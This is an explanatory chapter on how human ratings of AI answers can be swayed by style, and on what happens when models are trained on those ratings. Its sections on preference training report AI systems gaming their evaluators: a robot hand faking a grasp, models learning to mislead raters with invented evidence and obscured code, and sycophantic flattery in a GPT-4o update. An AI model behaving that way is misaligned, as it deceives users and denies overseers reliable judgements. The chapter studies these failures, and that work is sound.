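In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted mistakes in answers so they would know which ones were wrong. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways and edited the results by hand. For a question about dealing with stress, the seriously wrong answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Other versions were accurate but contained spelling or grammatical mistakes. Every version came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50.

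On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 377 crowd workers compared the answers in pairs. Another 20 people with postgraduate degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts, compared a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player rated 100 points higher should win about 64 per cent of games.

| Kind of answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
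|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 100 words, grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| About three serious factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Three serious errors lowered an answer's score from the crowd by 66 points, while halving the length of a correct answer lowered it by 121. The crowd therefore preferred the long, seriously wrong answer to the short, correct one, by a margin equivalent to winning 58 per cent of comparisons. The experts preferred the short, correct answer, by a margin equivalent to winning 69 per cent.

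A shorter answer contains less information, so it may have deserved to lose some points. But the crowd workers seem to have missed the errors rather than decided that the extra detail made up for them. When Wu and Aji asked crowd workers to judge accuracy separately, short answers with several serious errors scored 955 and short correct ones scored 963. The expert ratings are less certain, because each kind of answer appeared in as few as 28 of the experts' comparisons.

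### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, a website that began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, has collected comparisons like these from the public since 2023. It became the best-known leaderboard for language models. Its organisers have published under the names LMSYS, LMArena and now Arena. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Hiding the names stops people from favouring a famous brand, but nobody checks whether the winning answer was true.

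A simple count of wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method published in 1952 that also ranks sports teams and video-game players. It gives each system i a strength bᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(bᵢ − bⱼ)))

Two equally strong systems each win half the time. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, which lets it compare systems that no visitor has compared directly. If A is 0.4 stronger than B, and B is 0.4 stronger than C, A should beat C 69 per cent of the time. To convert a difference in strength into Elo points, we multiply it by 400/ln 10, or about 174.

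"Strength" here means the ability to win votes by any means. Suppose two systems are equally good, but voters like one system's style enough to give it a 0.4 advantage in strength. It will win 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60 per cent, of their contests. Its rating will be about 70 points higher (0.4 × 174), and anyone who reads the leaderboard as a ranking of ability will conclude that it is better.

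### How style control works

In 2024, the organisers tried to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their solution, which they called style control. They added a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(bᵢ − bⱼ + γz)))

Here z measures how much more of a style feature i's answer has than j's, and γ is the weight voters give to that feature. The computer estimates γ and the strengths together from the votes. For length, z is based on the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their total length. This ratio is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20, because twenty extra tokens matter more when both answers are short. The full version has four of these terms, for length, headings,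 bold text and lists, on a common scale.

In the example of the two equally good systems, γz is 0.4. If the computer estimates it correctly, it will attribute the whole 60 per cent win rate to style and give both systems the same strength. This works only if style varies enough in the data. If one system always wrote long answers and the other always wrote short ones, their contests alone couldn't show whether length or content was winning the votes, so the computer would also need data from other contests to estimate the effect of length.

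LMSYS found that length mattered far more than formatting, with a weight of 0.249 compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for each of the three formatting features. If two systems are equally strong, the one whose answer is one unit longer on the common scale would win 56 per cent of the time. Adjusting for style moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first, so its lead didn't depend on style.

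The adjustment covers only the features it measures. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a look at the votes by the AI newsletter Interconnects, found that GPT-4o-mini used distinctive lists and line breaks and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests. Users have good reason to vote against a model that refuses a reasonable request, but none of the adjustment's four terms accounts for refusals. They also don't account for confident wording, which misled Hosking and colleagues' raters.

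*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, an article by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang on Arena's current website, still sets out this regression with its four style features. The organisers later extended the method because newer models had become more emotionally expressive. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and a five-step scale of tone from very negative to very positive. Arena announced that it would introduce the extension in every category of the leaderboard.

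### Citations that don't support the claim

The same kind of analysis revealed a weakness in how people judge AI systems that search the web. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a section to Chatbot Arena in which systems cited their sources, and collected about 12,000 votes in seven weeks. Users favoured answers with more citations, even after the analysis allowed for other features.

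The researchers then used a language model to check whether each web page cited in about 800 conversations supported the claim it was cited for, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations were associated with more votes, with a weight of 0.29, but irrelevant ones had almost the same weight, 0.27. Contradicting citations had no detectable effect. Some of the irrelevant pages were loosely related to the claim, and some claims went slightly beyond what the source said, so even a user who clicked on the link might not have noticed the problem.

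This evidence is weaker than an experiment, as Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge. Systems that cite more pages may also search more thoroughly and write better answers, so users could be rewarding the answers rather than the citations. The language model will also have misclassified some citations. A direct test would add irrelevant citations to a random half of the answers without changing the text.

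### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta showed how much a company could gain by tuning a model for these voters. It released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. The announcement, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, gave a leaderboard score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", enough for second place. Users were puzzled that the downloadable model didn't seem better than models ranked below it.

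The version of Maverick that Meta submitted to LMArena was different from the one it offered for download. It was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and Meta described it as optimised for "conversationality". After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of its contests, with the requests, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) reported that its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. A user's post from 11 April, quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, put that version in 32nd place.

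In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised stricter policies. Meta had a partial defence, since the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and Meta had labelled this one experimental, according to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta didn't point out that the score belonged to a model nobody could download.

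Like GPT-4.5's persona prompt, the tuning may have changed the content of the answers as well as their style, so the fall from 2nd place to 32nd doesn't measure the effect of style alone. But the two versions shared a name and presumably an underlying model, so tuning for conversation seems to have raised the model by about thirty places.

### Who gets to practise on the voters?

Meta had also been testing other versions in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million Chatbot Arena contests and found that some companies could enter many unnamed variants of a model, see how each scored, and publish only the result they liked. Before the Llama 4 release, Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard. Google had ten between January and March 2025, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

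Private testing can raise a published score through luck, because every score is an estimate from a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues tested this by secretly submitting the same model twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those were ordinary 95 per cent margins, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score a little over 20 points too high.

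Real variants differ from one another, so their maker can gain more. The researchers entered two versions of another model, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. A 70-point style advantage, as in the earlier example, would be nearly twice that gap. The paper's simulations are less helpful, because the paper reports a gain from private testing of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

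A lucky score should drift back towards a published model's true rating as the model collects more votes, but a model with a style that voters like will keep winning. A company can find such a style by trial and error without knowing why it works, as the invented team in the first section did with polish.

Companies can also train on the data they collect. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while the makers of 83 open-weight models, which others can download, had received 30 per cent between them. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from nothing to 70 per cent lifted its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a set of questions like those Arena's visitors ask. It did little to improve performance on other tasks. The win rate alone doesn't show whether the model learned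 what voters like or became better at the particular questions they ask.

Several of the researchers disclose that they worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than its commercial rivals, so they had an interest in the outcome. But much of their evidence, such as the identical copies with different scores, doesn't depend on their motives.

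In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's organisers thanked the researchers and said they planned improvements, but disputed parts of the paper. They rejected one claim as unsupported by evidence and said that they show the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. In a comment reprinted in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, they said they had helped Meta with pre-release testing, as they had helped many other companies.

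This reply partly answers the charge of favouritism, but it also confirms that companies tested models before release. Even if many companies got help, others may have missed out because they didn't know to ask. Letting every company test 27 variants would make the contest fairer, but it wouldn't make the votes a better guide to accuracy, because all the companies could then learn what voters like.

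### When is style part of the quality?

Raters who prefer a well-formatted or longer answer aren't always making a mistake, because formatting and length can make an answer more useful. Numbered steps help a cook follow a recipe, and a table makes it easier to compare five phones. A student who asks for help with an equation may need the working as well as the result, which makes the answer longer.

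Voters reward length selectively. When Miroyan and colleagues looked only at requests for a simple fact, the weight of length fell from 0.334 to 0.156, as we would expect if people wanted detail mainly when it was useful. Users of their site also tended to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia. After reading some of the rejected answers, the researchers suggested that this was because long, general articles often didn't address the question or lacked the latest news. In Hosking and colleagues' data, scores rose with length only until the answers became repetitive.

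The person who typed a request also knows best what they wanted. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 of the contests. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the original user 68 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The users were probably wrong in some of the disagreements, but in others the experts may have misunderstood what the user needed.

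Style control can therefore remove real merit. Suppose the system with the 0.4 advantage writes longer answers because it shows its working, and readers learn more from them. Suppose also that longer answers usually win across the whole leaderboard for the same reason. Style control would then attribute the entire advantage to length and rate the two systems as equals, although one is better. The votes and the adjusted ratings would be the same if the extra length had only impressed people. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, and gives step-by-step reasoning as an example of something that might both improve and lengthen an answer.

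The ordinary ratings predict which system people will choose, while the adjusted ratings estimate which they would choose if the answers were equally long and formatted alike. The system with the higher adjusted rating isn't necessarily more accurate, because voters may still miss its errors. Somebody choosing a chatbot for customers to enjoy might reasonably use the ordinary ratings, but neither set is enough for somebody who needs correct medical information.

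A randomised experiment like the one described in the first section would show whether formatting wins votes, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials. To learn whether people were right to prefer the formatted version, researchers would also have to measure what readers could do afterwards. For example, they could ask readers to carry out the instructions, answer questions about the text or find an error planted in it. Headings are part of the answer's quality if they help readers find the error, but the formatting has misled readers if they prefer the version with headings and overlook the error more often in it.

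In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at recognising right answers, so the extra length was superficial for that purpose. The explanations might still have taught people something about physics or history, but the researchers didn't measure this. A student trying to learn the subject could have had good reason to prefer the longer version if it was true.

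## What happens when AI systems are trained to win human approval?

Developers also use ratings like these in preference training, which trains a model to produce the outputs that people prefer. Anything that sways the raters can then change how the model behaves, whether or not it makes the outputs better.

A simulated robot hand provided an early example. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which people compare pairs of video clips and choose the one that looks closer to the goal, in this case grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Presumably some of its early movements happened to look like a grasp from the camera's position, people preferred those clips, and training made such movements more common. OpenAI fixed the problem without changing the training method, by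 adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

### How preference training works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method in detail. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and learns to repeat whatever earns a high reward. Somebody normally has to define the reward in advance, which is hard for a task such as a backflip. Asking a person to score every attempt would take far too long. They therefore trained a second network to predict what people would say:

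1. The system attempts the task, and the software shows a person two clips of its attempts, each one or two seconds long.
2. The person says which clip is better, or that they are equally good, or that they can't compare them.
3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to give clips scores that predict these choices.
4. The system practises to earn higher scores from the reward model.

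These steps run at the same time, so people keep judging the system's latest attempts. The reward model turns its scores into predicted choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, which Chatbot Arena also uses. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because they make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. This assumption allows for random mistakes but not for a shared bias, which the reward model will learn as if it were part of the task.

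The method works very well when people can see what they are judging. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the robot practiced for about 70 hours. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand and got a less elegant result. But a person saw only a tiny fraction of the robot's practice. The reward model scored the rest, so the robot could also get high scores because of the reward model's mistakes.

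Christiano and colleagues trained a program to play the video game Pong using human comparisons of its behaviour. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model had learned only part of the goal. Collecting new comparisons throughout training reduced the problem, because people could mark down the strange behaviour once it appeared.

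Chatbot developers apply the same method to written answers. They usually start by training a language model on examples of good answers, then collect comparisons, train a reward model and optimise the language model against it.

### Why selection favours surface appeal

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have the language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. A made-up example shows how this amplifies a rater's bias. Suppose an answer's score is its quality, q, plus its surface appeal, s, from features such as confident wording. The two vary independently, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Quality has a variance of 1 and surface appeal a variance of 4, so appeal varies twice as widely.

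A rater who judged by this score wouldn't be hopeless. Given two random answers, they would pick the better one about 65 per cent of the time. But when we select answers by their score, quality accounts for only a fifth of the expected gain:

var(q) / (var(q) + var(s)) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2

An answer with a very high score is usually above average in both parts, and the part that varies more usually contributes more. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The score has a standard deviation of √5, or 2.24, so the highest-scoring of 16 answers is on average about 3.95 points above the mean, and only 0.79 of those points come from quality.

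| Answers to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in surface appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

Someone who could recognise quality perfectly would gain 1.77 from the same 16 answers. The rater's taste is the same in every row, but the score increasingly overstates quality as the selection gets stricter. Reinforcement learning applies similar pressure by changing the language model so that high-scoring answers become common.

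The share also depends on what the model can vary. If every answer were equally polished, s would have no variance and the rater would choose on quality alone. If a question is so hard that the model can only guess, its answers will differ mainly in how convincing they sound, so nearly all of the gain will come from appeal.

The assumption that quality and appeal are independent is doubtful. Some features that make an answer appealing may also improve it, as when a longer explanation teaches the reader more. If quality and appeal had a correlation of 0.5, choosing the best-rated of 16 answers would raise quality by 1.33 instead of 0.79. But making an answer more appealing can also make it worse, for example if it omits a necessary warning to sound confident. With a correlation of −0.75, the same choice would lower quality by 0.62.

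### When more optimisation makes answers worse

If quality and appeal are independent and normally distributed, stricter selection always raises quality somewhat. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derived the same formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, with random noise in place of surface appeal, but found that real reward models behave worse than it predicts.

Their experiment needed far more judgements than people could affordably provide, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. This model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models, either by picking the best of many answers or by reinforcement learning. The gold reward rose at first but later fell, even as scores from the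 smaller reward models kept rising, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

When the best of n answers is chosen, the gold reward follows the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. For the best of 16 answers d is 1.35, for the best of 1,000 it is 2.43, and for the best of 60,000 it is 3.16. To take invented values, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold reward will reach its peak of 1.0 at about 150 answers and fall to 0.66 by 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

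Their explanation for the fall is that a reward model learns from ordinary answers and is unreliable on extraordinary ones. If longer answers are nearly always better among its examples, it may learn to reward length even when the extra text is useless. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen optimised models write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. The toy model can't produce such a fall because it assumes that quality makes up the same share of the score however extreme the answer.

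Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also calculated that collecting fresh comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did for Pong, should limit the later fall but wouldn't recover the share of each gain that is due to noise, which is the loss in the toy model.

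These results concern the gap between a reward model and the rater it imitates, but not the rater's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues describe this omission as the main limitation of their work. If people wrongly prefer polished answers, a gold reward based on their choices will score those answers higher too, and training could make answers worse while the gold reward was still rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the effect changes with the number of comparisons.

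Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, with these methods. Correcting for length during training didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse. The model could evidently still exploit other surface features.

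### Wrong answers that became more convincing

To find out whether preference training also makes models better at misleading people, somebody has to test it on people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did so with two tasks whose correct answers were known. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference training.)

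One task was reading comprehension. The model chose between two answers to a question about a long text, typically about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them the text and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The other task was programming. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. In both tasks, participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

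For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The evaluators judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training.

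| | Reading, Arena votes | Reading, judged arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted before | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but true accuracy barely improved, and with the reward model based on Arena votes it seems to have slipped from about 52 to 50 per cent. To make the comparison fair, the last two rows count only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After the model was trained on judged arguments, the evaluators did worse than chance.

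The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the training as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators made more errors after the training, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

Training changed the answers themselves. Before training, the model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which exposed its error. Afterwards it argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research. Its programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' tests. In one example, a tidy program written before training passed 58 per cent of the official tests, but evaluators could easily see its error. A tangled program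 written after training passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 27 per cent of the official ones.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy improved, and the models misled people far less, but approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, evaluators often weren't sure about the right answers because training had not improved the arguments for them. A developer who relied on approval would have chosen the models trained to win it.

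### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on this work, but they found serious problems with the training when they examined the code. Their reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the software cut off the reading texts after about 480 tokens. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the text. Because the language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training could reward little except persuasive writing. When the researchers reran this training, the model nearly always chose "A" or nearly always chose "B", whatever the question.

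The researchers then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model (Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2), had it reason before answering and made some smaller fixes. Accuracy now rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training on the Arena-based reward. When they withheld part of the text again but kept the other changes, the newer model learned very little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

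According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team defended the missing text as realistic, since human evaluators also work with limited information. This defense is partly reasonable, because raters often judge answers without reading the sources. But a developer is unlikely to withhold the text from the model that has to answer the question, and Wen's team doesn't mention in its paper that it did so.

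The reanalysis refutes only part of the original study. Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three models and didn't repeat the tests with people. In the programming task, the software shortened only about a third of the problems, which is less damaging. The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so training can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. But the reading experiments show this mainly for a model with little chance of being right. In the toy model's terms, quality hardly varied, so nearly all the gain had to come from appeal. When the trained model could find the right answer, giving it was an effective way to earn the reward.

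Preference training can also make a model's answers more pleasing to evaluators but less informative. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after such training. Afterwards, more than 80 per cent of its responses got the top rating for satisfaction, a reported increase of 48 per cent. On one set of tasks, called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, but the comparison doesn't show that the misleading language caused the higher satisfaction.

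### Copying ChatGPT's manner

A developer can also give a model a pleasing style without collecting any ratings, by training it to copy a model that already has that style. In early 2023 many researchers trained small, freely available models on ChatGPT's published answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched ChatGPT. To check these claims, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on samples of ChatGPT's output, including conversations that users had shared online.

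About 70 crowd workers compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 per cent of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers were also impressed at first. But the copies did no better than the original small models on standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, and sometimes did worse. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers didn't help, but starting with a larger model did.

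In one example, ChatGPT and the copy both compared two methods of reinforcement learning. Each answer opened with an overview, listed the differences and finished with a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly correct and the copy's was completely wrong. A reader who didn't know the subject would have had trouble telling which to believe. The study had left out coding requests because crowd workers couldn't reliably judge them.

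The copies had become much better at following instructions and staying on the subject, so the crowd workers were responding to more than style. Their mistake was to treat this improvement as evidence of knowledge. Imitation could also teach facts when the examples were narrow enough. After training on 6,000 of ChatGPT's answers to questions resembling those in a trivia test, a copy came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a small model can learn ChatGPT's writing style from a broad sample of its answers, but that such a sample is far too small for it to learn the facts as well.

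### Do raters teach models to flatter?

AI systems can also win approval through sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Unlike polish, sycophancy changes the substance of an answer to suit the person asking.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of sycophancy in people's choices between pairs of answers, which the AI company Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They described each pair by 23 features and used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the choices. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. The 23 features predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. The same research found that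 optimising answers against reward models sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

Later work suggests that the raters' preference for agreement is weaker and less consistent than this might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of comparisons, including Chatbot Arena's, and accounted for whether the user was right. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs showed no difference. The biggest differences often came where agreement was appropriate, so raters in those cases weren't rewarding flattery.

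Models may also learn sycophancy before preference training, from the example answers used in an earlier stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy in several models, then measured how strongly their training data matched it. The example answers matched it about as well as the preference data did, except for one model, OLMo 3, where the preference data matched it more strongly.

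A weak preference in the data can still have a noticeable effect after optimisation. Suppose agreeableness accounts for a tenth as much variance in the score as quality does. By the calculation used earlier, the highest-scoring of 16 answers would be about half a standard deviation more agreeable than average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 nearly a full standard deviation. Most of the gain would be in quality, so the developer would have good reason to be pleased and might not notice the increase in agreeableness.

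Users may also judge flattering answers differently from paid raters, because a rater has no personal stake in whether a user was right to quarrel with a friend. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which people could prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with others.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

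OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thought had gone wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI said that a thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can also favour agreeable answers. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, which Willison quotes, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

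The same bias affected the checks before release. OpenAI compared the update with the existing version in a trial, and the small number of users given the update seemed to like it. The company's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and a few were concerned about its tone. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well. But the update had been trained partly on signs of what users liked, so testing whether they liked it was unlikely to reveal the problem.

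OpenAI's own rules already discouraged this behaviour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from those it wanted. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and didn't publish a test with the thumbs-up reward removed. Fortune also reported a hacker's claim to have obtained the model's hidden instructions from before and after the withdrawal, with differences that could have contributed to the flattery. We therefore can't tell from this episode how much of the change came from training on approval.

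OpenAI promised to test models for sycophancy before release and to refine its training and instructions, as it also announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said it would in future hold back a model because of testers' doubts, even if users preferred it.

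## What makes human evaluation harder to fool?

OpenAI checked its flattering GPT-4o update partly by asking whether users liked it, so the check shared a bias with the training. Developers who want a sounder check can hire judges with more skill, show them more of the work, give them an AI assistant or use an automatic test instead. Skilled judges and fuller evidence have the best experimental support, but they cost more than a quick vote from a crowd.

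### Readers who work with language models

Some people recognise machine-written articles almost perfectly. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to read articles of under 1,000 words and say whether a person or a machine had written each one. Half the articles came from American publications such as the New York Times and Scientific American. A language model wrote the other half, each based on the title, subtitle and length of a real article.

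Four of the readers never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. They correctly identified 57 per cent of the machine-written articles but also labelled about 52 per cent of the human ones as machine-written, which is barely better than guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The other five regularly used language models to write or edit. On the same 60 articles, they correctly identified 93 per cent of the machine-written articles and mislabelled only about 3 per cent of the human ones. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right. By contrast, a few minutes of training had raised the accuracy of Clark and colleagues' readers only to 55 per cent.

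The five experts then read another 240 articles, half of them written by machines. Some of the machine-written articles came from models the experts knew less well, and GPT-4o had paraphrased others to disguise their origin. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, gave the list to OpenAI's o1-pro and told it to write articles that avoided them. Across all 300 articles, the majority of the experts misjudged one, a machine-written article that they thought a person had written.

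One of the five readers caught at least 87 per cent of the machine's articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17 per cent of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of its disguised ones, mainly because this reader treated contractions and slang as signs of a human. The group's vote was still accurate because the others relied on different clues. If all five had trusted slang, they would have made the same mistake. One looked at names, since nearly two-thirds of GPT-4o's articles mentioned an Emily or a Sarah, and another considered whether the quotations sounded like real speech.

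These results seem to conflict with Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, in which frequent chatbot users did no better than other people. Much of the difference may come from the kind of experience people had. Using language models for other tasks didn't make Russell and colleagues' readers good at detecting machine prose, so the experts probably learned by reading and correcting a lot of it. Asking people how often they use a chatbot doesn't show whether they have done that.

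The experts also read articles of hundreds of words, usually in the model's normal formal style, while the interrogators saw only a few short messages from a model that might have been told to write casually. The expert whom o1-pro fooled made the same mistake as many of those interrogators. Russell and colleagues didn't test their experts in conversation, so we can't tell how well those experts would have done against GPT-4.5 with its persona.

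Nine readers is also a very small sample. The researchers chose the first expert for an outstanding score, but they recruited the other four for having a similar background, and all four did well. The clues may not last either. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on the stock phrases of language models and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. They also warn that telltale words can reveal a trend across many texts but can't prove who wrote a particular one.

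Each expert cost about $865, so the panel cost roughly $14 per article. That is reasonable for checking an essay before accusing a student of cheating, but far too much for checking every post on a forum. Pangram, a commercial detector, was about as accurate as the panel and would be more practical for forums.

### Which change reversed Microsoft's result?

Recognising that a machine wrote a text doesn't show how good the text is. The clearest evidence on judging quality comes from machine translation, where researchers re-examined one claim by changing who judged the translations and what the judges were shown.

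In 2018, Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one translation at a time, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The team included some deliberately damaged translations to catch careless workers.

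Microsoft's evaluation closely followed the practice of the Conference on Machine Translation's annual contest, and the company published its data so that others could check its claim of parity. But its definition of parity is easier to meet when judges notice less. Hayes and Ford had criticised the Turing test for the same reason.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, pointed out that half of the Chinese sentences had originally been written in English and translated into Chinese for the contest, so Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler and less varied than original text, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's ratings, they found that the human translations scored higher than the system's on sentences originally written in Chinese, but not on the others.

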